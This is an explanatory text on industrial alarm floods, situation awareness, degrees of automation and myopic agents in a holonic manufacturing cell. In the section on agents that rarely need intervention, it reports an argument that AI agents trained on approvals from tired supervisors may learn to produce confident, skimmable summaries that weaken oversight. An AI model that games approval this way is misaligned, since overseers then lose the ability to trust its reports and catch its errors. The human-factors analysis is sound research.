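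An alarm flood usually begins with a single event. When the cooling valve in the example reaches its limit, the reactor's high-temperature alarm sounds, followed by a second one at a higher threshold and another for rising pressure. The product drifts out of specification and sets off a quality alarm. Then an automatic interlock stops the feed. The feed pump trips, the tank upstream fills and the units downstream run short, and each of these sets off more alarms. Engineers set the thresholds one sensor at a time, and each alarm may be reasonable by itself. A reading that hovers around its threshold adds to the flood, because its alarm can clear and sound again many times a minute.

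Answering the alarms one by one doesn't help much. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated chemical process with 22 alarms, notes that acknowledging an alarm does not change the process. Whoever responds has to find the underlying fault, and by then the controllers may already be at their limits compensating for it.

### The Milford Haven explosion

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on Sunday 24 July 1994 followed about five hours of this. The outline below comes from HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

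In the morning, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at once. Lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, which supplied the others, and staff shut that unit down. During the morning they also shut down every unit of the neighbouring cracking plant except the fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

In the unit that was still running, the outlet valve of a process vessel had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas away for burning. A drum on that line was meant to catch stray liquid, but it could not handle so much. Liquid broke through and the drum's outlet pipe failed.

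About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and ignited some 110 metres away. The explosion disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the remaining fires burn. They went out on the Tuesday evening.

HSE's investigators found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. The control system had 2,040 alarms, and its designers had given 87% of them high priority, so the operators could not use the priority label to choose between them.

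The operators could see individual readings, a valve position that was wrong, and a list of alarms growing faster than they could read it, but they had no screen with an overview of the process. A simple mass balance, which compares what flows into a vessel with what flows out, would have exposed the fault, because liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving by its normal outlet. These data are of little use if the operator has to collect them from several screens and subtract them during an alarm flood.

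In Endsley's terms, the failure began at level 1, but inattention is a poor description of it, because an operator who checked the valve and believed the display would have perceived its state wrongly through no fault of their own. HSE also blamed poor maintenance of plant and instruments, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Its full report of 1997 recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rest on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. Analysts commonly give such a response a failure probability of 0.1, but that figure applies to a well-designed system, not to one that sends a desk an alarm every 2.4 seconds.

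### Benchmark rates and what averages hide

The usual benchmarks for the number of alarms per operator now come from two documents, EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an organisation of plant owners and operators. It dates from 1999 and reached its fourth edition in December 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation.

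| Alarms in 10 minutes | Judgement | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| About 1, as a long-run average | Very likely to be acceptable | ISA-18.2 |
| About 2, as a long-run average | The most an operator can manage | ISA-18.2 |
| More than 10 | Alarm flood | ISA-18.2 |
| 20 to 100 after an upset | Hard to cope with | EEMUA 191 |
| More than 100 after an upset | Excessive; the operator will probably give up on the alarm system | EEMUA 191 |

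The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 250 in 10 minutes. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reproduces definitions under which an alarm flood ends only when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes, so a brief lull doesn't split one long flood into several short ones.

ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of the time in alarm flood, measured over at least 30 days. A refinery fire in Ohio on 20 September 2022 exposed a weakness in this target. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report on the fire, notes that 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours. A plant could have a seven-hour flood every month, all of it on one person's shift, and still meet the target.

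The alarm rate at Toledo's control desk had looked healthy before the day of the fire. It averaged between about 5 and 8 alarms an hour from January to March 2022, and 9.5 an hour on the day before the fire. On the day of the fire, it averaged 254.5 an hour. The desk received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours up to the fire, and for four of those hours the rate was above 50 alarms per 10 minutes.

That evening, operators were struggling with a drum that was overfilling with naphtha, a flammable liquid. At 5:41 pm one of them opened a valve to send some of it to another unit. That unit then overflowed into a drum that supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers. The high-level alarm for the fuel gas drum sounded at 6:10. A control-room operator radioed the crew outside at 6:17, after 55 alarms in seven minutes. Two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, were releasing naphtha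 from the drum onto the ground when the vapour ignited at 6:46 and killed them. The valve opened at 5:41 stayed open until 7:04.

The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow into the fuel gas drum from the unit that had overflowed. This alarm was the clue to the liquid's source, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

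ISA-18.2 describes several ways to reduce the number of alarms in a flood. A deadband keeps an alarm from clearing until the reading has moved well away from the threshold, and a time delay prevents brief excursions from triggering an alarm. Shelving lets an operator temporarily hide a known alarm. State-based alarming turns off alarms that are irrelevant in the current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is deliberately off. The CSB concluded that more use of deadbands and delays would have made the flood manageable enough for the operators to stop the naphtha.

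That conclusion looks optimistic given CSB's own counts. In the last 75 minutes, 203 different alarms sounded a total of 765 times, and the six most frequent made up 47% of the total. If each of those six had sounded only once, about 410 alarms would have remained, or 55 every 10 minutes. Even if each of the 203 had sounded only once, the rate would have been 27 every 10 minutes, still in the range that EEMUA 191 calls hard to cope with. Designers therefore have to group or suppress alarms that follow from one cause, as well as remove repeats. But suppressing alarms can also hide a problem from operators. Earlier in the evening, an operator had shelved two high-level alarms on the tower that was overflowing, which cut the noise but also removed a reminder of the problem.

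In June 2024, CSB asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for individual alarm floods, including at least one for the peak alarm rate. CSB's *Status Change Summary* records that the refinery's new owner has since adopted the EEMUA guidance and checks alarm flood figures daily and monthly.

### The dispute over the concept

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel think that a statement such as "the operators at Toledo lost situation awareness" explains nothing. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) uses the term "folk model" for a concept that sounds scientific but mostly gives a familiar observation a new name. The explanation is circular, because the investigator says the operator missed the blocked valve due to a loss of situation awareness, then infers that loss from the fact that the operator missed the valve.

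Dekker and Hollnagel's main example was complacency, another popular explanation for errors with automation, but they aimed the argument at situation awareness as well. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no observation can prove these models wrong, and that people stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to study what people do rather than mental states that nobody can observe. Twenty years later, they extended their criticism to the whole profession in *The ironies of human factors*.

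The term "situation awareness" can do harm outside research. People have been accused in investigations, court cases and inquests of having "lost situation awareness", as though it were an object they were responsible for keeping.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept of situation awareness. They argued that awareness can be checked against a ground truth. If an operator believes a valve is 70% open, for example, a researcher can compare that belief with the valve's actual position. Awareness is also distinct from performance, since a person can do well for a long time without it and fail only when something unexpected happens. The concept helps in choosing a remedy too, because an operator who is overloaded needs different help from one who has time to spare but misunderstands what the plant is doing.

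Both sides of the dispute over circularity are right, but about different uses of the term. In a SAGAT experiment, the researcher measures awareness before the outcome is known. The score may fail to predict that outcome, which answers the charge that the concept is unfalsifiable. After an accident, there is no such score. The investigator infers a lack of awareness from the error and then offers it as the cause, which is the circle that Dekker and Hollnagel describe. At Milford Haven, "the display indicated that a closed valve was open" is a better explanation than "the operators lost awareness", and it identifies something an engineer can fix.

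The defence rests on the weight of the experimental evidence, but Bakdash and colleagues later showed how selective counting can make such evidence look stronger than it is. A moderate correlation is enough to answer the charge that the concept is empty, but it gives little support to the view that awareness is the main cause of good or bad performance.

### Awareness spread across people and machines

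SAGAT, SPAM and SART all rely on questioning individuals, but in a large plant there may be no individual who understands the whole situation. In 2006 Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed the theory of distributed situation awareness, in which awareness belongs to the entire system of people and equipment. Each agent, human or artificial, holds the part it needs for its own task. These parts must be compatible but can differ, and one agent can make up for a gap in another's awareness. The system depends on information reaching the agent that needs it in time.

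This describes Toledo rather well. The control-room operators had opened the valve, a flow sensor had registered the surge into the fuel gas drum, and the crew outside was dealing with the liquid that came out of the drum. Nearly all the information needed to work out where the naphtha was coming from was available, but nobody combined it in time.

Factories run by cooperating agents divide information this way on purpose. In a holonic version of the reactor, the valve's holon would store its position history, an order holon would record which job depended on the reactor, and maintenance software would record when someone last cleaned the valve. Each could work correctly while the valve went on blocking. A designer taking the distributed view would ask which agent compares the valve position with the temperature, and whom it informs when the two stop matching. If no agent makes that comparison,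 better questionnaires on the operator's awareness will not reveal the gap.

Endsley and others object that software stores and transmits data without understanding it, so calling it aware stretches the word too far. The objection matters in practice because, if stored data count as awareness, a plant with excellent records will seem well informed even when its operator is confused. Toledo's control system registered the decisive flow 22 times in one minute, but the valve stayed open for another half hour.

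## How much to automate: evidence on operators outside the loop

Operators lose track of a process partly because of the tasks automation leaves them. Designers can avoid this by automating less, but they then give up some of the speed and consistency they wanted from automation. Researchers have tried to measure this trade-off in experiments for several decades.

### Four functions, each automated to some level

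In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed the scheme that most of these experiments use. It divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different level. *What to Automate* (2013) uses "type" of automation to mean which function is automated, and "level" to mean how control is divided between person and machine.

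The table applies the scheme to the reactor whose cooling valve is slowly blocking with scale.

| Function | Operator does it | Shared | Machine does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Looks up the valve position | Screen highlights unusual readings | System selects the readings to show |
| Analyse it | Works out why the valve keeps opening | Screen shows the expected valve position beside the actual one | System reports scale in the valve and the time left |
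| Decide | Chooses between cutting the feed, using a standby valve and stopping | System recommends one option | System chooses |
| Act | Changes each setting by hand | Operator starts a sequence that the system carries out | System starts and completes the sequence |

A plant can combine entries from different columns. For instance, it could fully automate diagnosis and leave the decision entirely to the operator.

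Each function also has finer levels of automation. A system that makes decisions may wait for the operator's consent, or it may go ahead unless the operator vetoes the plan. These designs look similar on a screen, but when the operator is busy elsewhere, the first takes no action while the second carries out a plan that no one has considered.

Researchers combine the functions and levels into a degree of automation, meaning how much of the whole job the machine does. One system has a higher degree than another if it automates the same functions to a higher level or also automates later functions. This gives a ranking without a unit of measurement, and some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. For example, it is unclear whether a system that gives an excellent diagnosis but no recommendation is more automated than one that gives a crude diagnosis and a recommendation.

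### Taking over after an expert system fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a navigation task to study how people who have been out of the loop take over from automation. An expert system, a program that applies specialist rules to reach a recommendation, made some or all of the decisions, and participants had different amounts of control over its choices. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide unaided.

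Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. A later synthesis expressed the results as rank correlations, where −1 means that every step up in automation went with a worse result and 0 means no consistent pattern. The correlation was −0.84 both for performance after the failure and for awareness.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route compares the alternatives and remembers why one was better, while someone who only watches a machine choose can see the same information without comparing them. Similarly, the reactor operator has to keep asking how much cooling is left if they regularly decide how to respond to a blocking valve, but not if they only watch the system decide.

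The drawback they measured was slower decisions, which matter little when a valve will take six hours to reach its limit but a great deal when a vessel is about to overflow.

Other laboratory experiments gave different results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported that more automation in a dynamic control task was associated with better situation awareness (a rank correlation of +0.60) and, surprisingly, higher workload (+0.80). Most such experiments were too small to be conclusive on their own.

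### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and averaged the rank correlations.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
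| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine performance and worse recovery when the automation failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. According to NASA slides on the subject, the harm is greatest the first time the automation fails.

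The result in the first row of the table has the strongest support. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The workload result was of borderline statistical significance.

Onnasch and colleagues then looked at six experiments in which the automation went from supporting analysis to selecting the action. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable once the automation selects the action, which fits the idea that active choice maintains awareness. They also rejected the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase in their data seemed to bring some benefit and some added risk, with no safe middle level.

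The finding about selecting actions has become influential, but its figure of −0.90 comes from just two of the six experiments, because the other four didn't measure manual performance after a breakdown. The finding gives designers a reason to be careful at this boundary, but they can't use it to predict how badly a particular plant's operators would do.

The ranking method also lost information because the team treated statistically insignificant differences as ties, which can hide real effects in small studies. Most participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts in realistic simulations. None of those three involved a chemical or nuclear plant.

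### A test with licensed nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professional plant operators. Eight licensed crews followed operating procedures with the help of a computerised procedure system in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of an entire nuclear power plant. Each crew worked once with manual procedures and once with each of three degrees of automation.

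In each scenario, the crew first spent about 30 minutes testing the pressure relief system. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could isolate it by closing a second valve, the block valve. A disturbance such as a leak or a pump trip followed, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both events brought the relief system into use again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve while handling other problems.

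The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. With more automation, situation awareness increased, contrary to the prediction, but the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems.

The result fitted a view that Jamieson and Skraaning already held. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, traced their disillusionment with such models to simulator research that began in 1997. Elsewhere, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that no one can reliably deduce from laboratory data how people will perform in complex systems. A nuclear crew might escape the problem because its members have years of training, check one another's work, and have many sources of information besides the automated aid.

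Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- The procedure system never failed. A valve failed, and a more automated aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important various process parameters were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
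- The operators' own ratings agreed with the lumberjack effect, and the experimenters gave them too little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine work and failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To answer the objection about sample size, they added comparable data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They thought the operators' ratings were worth recording but were weaker evidence than the crews' behavior, since people may simply dislike unfamiliar automation.

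The extra data are a reasonably good answer to the fourth objection. With eight crews alone, a difference between two conditions would have to exceed about one standard deviation of the crews' individual differences to have an 80% chance of being detected.

The first objection is harder to dismiss, but it applies to only part of the problem. Industrial automation often works as designed while the equipment it controls fails, as when the outlet valve at Milford Haven stuck shut. The experiment is a fair test of that situation, and the crews coped equally well at every degree of automation. It did not test how crews cope when a procedure system skips a step or recommends the wrong one. Surprise is also what makes a first failure so harmful, and the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first scenario because all four included a stuck relief valve.

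The critics have the better case on awareness. The rise is real, but it was measured after the scenario ended and covers only what the crews considered important. An operator who has to take over also needs to know the current pressure.

Control room designers should therefore not use the correlations from the 2014 synthesis to predict how trained crews will perform. The nuclear study also does not establish that automating decisions is safe, because no crew in it had to recover from a wrong decision by the machine.

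### Complacency, automation bias and loss of skill

Three mechanisms can make an operator slower or less accurate after a period of automation. They call for different remedies, though people often fail to distinguish them.

Complacency means checking the automation less because it has been reliable. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do several flight tasks at once while automation monitored the engine instruments. Participants detected about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it varied. When they had only the instruments to watch, they detected failures well in both cases, so the problem came largely from other work competing for their attention. An operator with three other units to run will likewise spend less time checking a unit that has caused no trouble.

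Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*, warn nuclear designers that when operators rely too much on automation, the process can drift a long way before anyone notices. They also describe operators who trust automation too little and turn off useful automation. A campaign against complacency can easily cause such distrust.

An operator with automation bias pays attention but gives the machine's recommendation too much weight. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task in which the gauges were always correct and in view. When an automated aid failed to point out an event, participants with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, participants followed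 it in about 65% of cases.

Even an operator who watches closely and disagrees with the machine can lose skill. This loss is hard to measure in plants because nobody wants to switch off the automation to test for it, but it has been studied in medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. A loss of about a fifth within months would still be fast for experienced specialists.

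In the reactor example, a complacent operator does not look at the valve position. An operator with automation bias sees that the valve is at 70% but believes the system's message that cooling is normal. An operator who has lost the skill realises that the message is wrong, then cuts the feed too sharply and upsets the next unit. Showing the valve position more prominently would help the complacent operator, might help the one with automation bias, and would not help the one who has lost the skill.

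### Agents that rarely need intervention

Newer AI agents can plan and carry out long tasks with little help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that supervising such agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

Their argument starts from Bainbridge's ironies and adds two features of these agents. The first is that an agent produces plans, explanations and intermediate results faster than a person can review them, and may keep asking for permission to continue. People get tired of approving and stop reading what they approve. Software developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent seldom needs help, developers also become less familiar with the code and find even simple faults hard to fix.

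The second feature is that developers often use human approval to train these systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful supervision even harder.

This position paper combines older research on automation with recent studies and personal accounts, mostly about coding agents and chatbots, and has no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence concerns quite different activities, such as essay writing, where people who used a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Mitchell and colleagues call that evidence initial, and we can infer little from it about whether a person can catch an agent's mistake.

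Approval fatigue probably occurs in plants too. It sets in when people get many requests and few of them matter, as would happen in a control room with badly designed agents. An operator who has approved 300 harmless route changes for parts on a conveyor is unlikely to study the next one.

Other parts apply less well to industrial plants. A developer can leave an agent's code unmerged until someone has reviewed it, but a reactor keeps heating while the operator reads. Plants usually have interlocks that act regardless of what the agent or operator decides, and few coding projects have safeguards as dependable. Process operators also follow procedures on equipment they know, and many train on simulators, so their skills may fade more slowly than those of a developer using an agent in an unfamiliar language. The feedback loop applies only if somebody retrains the plant's agents on operators'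 approvals. Anyone who plans to do this should first check a sample of the approvals against what happened afterwards.

### What to leave with the operator

The evidence is weakest on exactly how much to automate and more useful on which functions to automate. Designers can automate acquiring and analysing information fairly freely, as long as operators can see the readings behind the diagnosis. Automating decisions needs more justification. Onnasch and colleagues advise keeping operators involved in deciding and acting wherever a poor manual takeover would have serious consequences. For failures that develop in seconds, Bainbridge's advice to make the response automatic still applies, because even an operator who is fully aware of the situation would be too slow.

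A flight experiment gives some support for leaving the final decision with the person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release than under full automation. The experiment tested attention while the automation was working, so it is weaker evidence about taking over after a failure.

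Whether automatic decisions are worth the risk depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose a plant has 100 disturbances a year. Each costs €1,000 in lost production when the operator decides and €200 when the machine does. In a small fraction of them, f, the usual response is wrong, and missing this costs €1 million. The operator who has been making the decisions misses it 10% of the time, and the operator who has been watching the machine misses it 30% of the time. The expected annual costs are:

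Operator decides: 100 × €1,000 + 100 × f × 0.1 × €1,000,000

Machine decides: 100 × €200 + 100 × f × 0.3 × €1,000,000

The two are equal when f is 0.004, or one disturbance in 250. If the usual response is wrong more often than that, the operator should decide. These figures are invented, so a plant would need its own estimates of how often the machine's choice will be wrong and how much worse its operators get at catching the error. The 2014 synthesis and the nuclear study differ on the second quantity. The split also need not be permanent, since some designs shift control according to the operator's state.

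Operators need more than a confirmation button if the decision is to remain theirs. Approving a single recommendation involves little of the active work that seems to preserve awareness, and it exposes the operator to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's, or presenting several options instead of one. In the reactor, the system could show the valve trend and prompt the operator for a diagnosis before showing its own. If the two differ, the operator has a specific reason to look again. This takes time, so it suits a valve that will reach its limit by evening but would be a nuisance on a conveyor that reroutes parts every few seconds. On the conveyor, people can set the limits within which agents act alone and focus on the cases outside them.

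### Keeping the operator practised

Even a good division of work leaves the operator without practice in whatever the machine does. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, which remains sensible where the process can tolerate it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. Besides moving valves, operators should practice diagnosis and choice, because a more capable agent takes these over. This practice reduces routine performance somewhat, which a plant should plan for as it does for other maintenance.

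Operators should also experience their first automation failure in training. Some experiments have found that people use automated aids differently after experiencing failures. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 synthesis included such training, so it is unclear how much it would reduce the lumberjack effect. A simulator session in which the system recommends the wrong valve with no sign of uncertainty would be a better test than the usual session, in which equipment breaks but the automation works correctly.

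Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. In a plant, the error would have to appear only in the recommendation on the screen, and software would have to keep it from reaching the equipment. One planted error a week would give about 50 trials a year. An operator who misses one in ten would miss about five, while one who misses one in a thousand would most likely miss none. A plant could therefore tell the two apart within a year, whereas doing so from its records of real upsets might take a century. Operators who know about the scheme will probably check more carefully, so the real miss rate may be somewhat higher than the measured one.

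## Myopic agents: what local decisions gain and cost

Operators who supervise cooperating agents have to anticipate what the agents will do together. This is difficult when each agent decides using only local information, such as the queues at two nearby machines. Myopic decisions keep the agents quick and simple, but can waste production time and occasionally bring a factory to a standstill.

### Social and temporal myopia

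According to Zambrano Rey, behaviour is myopic when agents cannot balance their own objectives with those of the whole system, which then performs worse. Myopia has a social and a temporal dimension. Social myopia is too little knowledge of other agents. An agent may lack the data, or the computing power to work out their implications. Temporal myopia is too little knowledge of later consequences, because the agent has no time to compare alternatives or no way to forecast. AI-safety writers use "myopic" differently, for agents trained to value only near-term reward.

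Suppose products A and B are both ready for their next operation. Robot 1 can process either of them in 20 seconds, and robot 2 can process only A, in 25 seconds. A's agent picks robot 1 because that finishes A soonest. B has to wait, so completing both products takes 40 seconds. If A goes to robot 2 instead, B can use robot 1 straight away. A then finishes 5 seconds later, but B finishes 20 seconds earlier, and both are complete after 25 seconds.

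A's agent has no data on B, which is social myopia. If B arrived 5 seconds later, data on the products already waiting would not help, and A's agent would need a forecast of B's arrival. Without that forecast, the agent would be temporally myopic. It would pick robot 1 again, and B would still finish at 40 seconds. The two kinds of myopia are closely related because the later consequences of a choice depend on how other agents respond to it. Even with complete information about B, an agent whose only objective is to finish A early will pick robot 1.

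Agents can remain myopic even when they negotiate. Zambrano Rey analyses a system in which each part asks several machines for offers, and each machine offers places in its queue at different prices. The part can bargain for a better place, but it has no information about the other parts' negotiations. It also bargains for only one operation at a time, so it could win a cheap place at a machine far from the only one that can do the next operation.

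### Potential fields in the Valenciennes cell

Much of the research on myopic behaviour in manufacturing uses a small assembly cell at the University of Valenciennes, now UPHF. The cell has seven stations around a one-way monorail: a unit that loads and unloads plates, three assembly stations, an automatic inspection unit, a manual recovery station, and an optional fourth assembly station. The track has a main loop and four cross-sections, which give some choice of route. Self-propelled shuttles carry the products, which are letters built from small components on a plate. Each shuttle also carries a small laptop that runs its agent.

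The letter B takes seven assembly operations, including three in which a station mounts an axis. Three of the four assembly stations can mount an axis, so the agent has to choose a machine and a route several times for each product. It can do so by means of potential fields, signals that machines emit to attract products. The method works as follows:

1. Each machine emits a separate field for every operation it can perform.
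2. The machine's controller updates the strength of the field as work arrives and finishes.
3. The field weakens with distance, which the system measures as travel time.
4. At a junction, the shuttle's agent reads the fields for its next operation and steers towards the strongest.
5. At the next junction it compares the fields again and may change its destination.

Zambrano Rey gives a formula for the strength of a field at the machine itself, before distance weakens it. In simplified notation, it is:

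attractiveness = a × (M − W − R)

Here, a is 1 if the machine is available for the operation and 0 if not. M is the maximum attractiveness, which is 200 in the Valenciennes cell. W is the total processing time of the products waiting in the queue, and R is the processing time left on the product in the machine, both in seconds.

Suppose one station has a waiting product that needs 20 seconds and a product in progress with 10 seconds left. Its attractiveness is 200 − 20 − 10 = 170. A second station has an empty queue and has just begun a 20-second operation, so its attractiveness is 180. If both are equally far away, the shuttle heads for the second. If that station breaks down, a becomes 0 and its field disappears, so at the next junction the shuttle heads for the first station instead. After the repair, the field returns. Derigent and colleagues use this as an example of emergent behaviour,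 because products avoid a broken machine and later return to it without explicit instructions.

The formula counts the work ahead of a new product but not how long the new product's own operation will take. In the two-robot example, both idle robots would have an attractiveness of 200, so A's choice would depend only on distance. The omission does not matter in the Valenciennes cell, where every assembly operation takes 20 seconds at any station that can do it, but it would matter in a factory with fast and slow machines.

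The formula also leaves out shuttles that are still on their way. Pach, Adam and colleagues (2014) explain in *Switching between levels of Decision Making in MAS Organisation* that a field weakens when a product enters the machine or its queue. Until then, several shuttles at different junctions can read the same strong field and set off for the same free place.

### Why designers keep short-sighted agents

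Potential fields are somewhat less efficient than the best possible schedule. UPHF's *Reporting*, which records benchmark results for the cell, gives total production times of 448 and 395 respectively, a difference of 13%. However, Pach and colleagues needed an hour to compute an optimal plan for the same cell. If a robot stops, the shuttles cannot wait that long for a new plan. A shuttle that follows fields only has to compare a few numbers at the next junction.

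*La gestion de la myopie en architecture distribuée* (Adam, 2017) calls myopia "absolutely essential" to the efficiency of distributed systems. Agents attached to physical devices have to react quickly, so they should not search through many possible solutions. In a holonic system, agents near the bottom consider fewer situations and choose from fewer actions, while those higher up have more choice and mostly guide the ones below.

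Myopic agents are also easier to build and to move to another plant. An optimising program needs a mathematical model of the whole system, and UPHF warns that this ties the software closely to one installation. Potential fields only require a standard format for the signals that machines and shuttles exchange. They tolerate faults well, because a broken machine stops attracting work and the shuttles do not depend on a central computer.

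### Nervousness, deadlock and unwanted states

In the two-robot example, a myopic choice wastes 15 seconds. Researchers call this result a local optimum, because A's agent has done the best it can for A but the system does worse. Other effects appear only when many agents interact.

One problem with myopic agents is nervousness, in which they react abruptly to every change without forecasting the result. A place that opens in one queue may draw several shuttles away from their routes, and the new production sequence can then upset plans for maintenance, purchasing and stock. Machines that respond to potential fields can have the same problem. In *Effective, energy-aware control of a production system*, Pach, Berger and colleagues (2013) used these fields to save energy, and measured production time, energy use and how often machines switched state. Counting the switches was sensible because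 a control system could save electricity while starting and stopping its machines far too often.

A more serious effect is deadlock. Zambrano Rey simulated the cell with 28 identical products and three assembly stations, using a rule that sent each product to the machine that would be free soonest. When a place opened in a queue, all the products chose that machine and crowded into the inner loop near the stations until no shuttle could move. The deadlock did not occur when the fourth assembly station was active, because some products went to the other side of the cell. Potential fields completed the same order with three stations, but this was a single simulated run. Derigent and colleagues warn that emergent behaviour can lead to deadlock with agents of this kind too.

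A factory can also keep running but settle into a pattern nobody wants. *Engineering hierarchical complex systems* (2012) recommends simulating a self-organising factory to find such patterns, then designing the control strategy to avoid them, adding another level of decision-making if necessary. This is good advice, but it only protects against patterns that appear in the simulation.

### What an operator can anticipate

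Myopic agents make projection, the third level of Endsley's model of situation awareness, particularly hard. An operator may see a shuttle heading for a station, but the shuttle's agent will choose again at the next junction. In the Valenciennes cell, the minimum travel time between neighbouring junctions is 3 to 13 seconds, so a prediction can be out of date almost as soon as the operator makes it. A better prediction would require combining the strength of every field with the position and next operation of every shuttle, which nobody can do by eye for ten shuttles.

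The operator's interventions can also have unexpected results. When the operator takes a station out of service for cleaning, its attractiveness falls to zero, and every shuttle heading for it chooses another station at its next junction. The shuttles may spread out over the remaining stations or all go to the same one, depending on where they are at the time.

Combining a central plan with local decisions can make this even harder. In Pach and colleagues' system, shuttles begin by following the optimal plan. If an agent detects a disturbance that affects its own plan, only that agent switches to potential fields, and it keeps using them until it has completed its product. The operator may then see seven shuttles following the plan and three using potential fields, and the two groups will respond differently to the same full queue.

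A display could mark which shuttles have left the plan and show where each one is heading. It could also warn the operator when more shuttles are heading for a station than its queue can hold. This would be easy to calculate in the Valenciennes cell, where each queue holds only one or two shuttles. But Zambrano Rey tested no such display and left the integration of people to future work. In the thesis, Zambrano Rey explains that integrating people is difficult because the architecture is decentralised, decisions are made very often, and it is hard to give people a global view of what the agents are doing.

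### Five roles for a global entity

Designers can reduce myopia by adding a global entity, the upper unit with a wider view in a semi-heterarchical system. Zambrano Rey found five roles for it in earlier research. The table lists them by how much autonomy they leave the local agents, from least to most.

| Role | What the global entity does | In the two-robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving | Works out all or part of the schedule for the local agents to carry out | Sends A to robot 2 |
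| Evaluating | Judges the local agents' proposals against the objective of the system | Rejects A's proposal to use robot 1 |
| Tuning | Adjusts the parameters of a local decision rule | Makes A's rule give more weight to robot 1's expected workload |
| Selecting | Chooses which rule the local agents use | Switches A to a rule that prefers the robot with fewer other uses |
| Influencing | Changes the information that the local agents get from their surroundings | Weakens the field that draws A to robot 1 |

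Resolving gives the most control over the outcome, but a disturbance may make the schedule useless, and the local agents then have to work without it. Evaluating means the global entity doesn't have to build a schedule from scratch, but the local agents have to wait for its decision. Tuning and selecting can run in the background while the local agents keep working. In a factory with constant disturbances, however, the global entity may not keep up, and the agents will be using a rule that suited earlier conditions.

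Influencing fully preserves the agents' ability to react, but it is probably the slowest role, and its results are uncertain because the agents still make their own choices. A person could also play this role by adjusting the fields.

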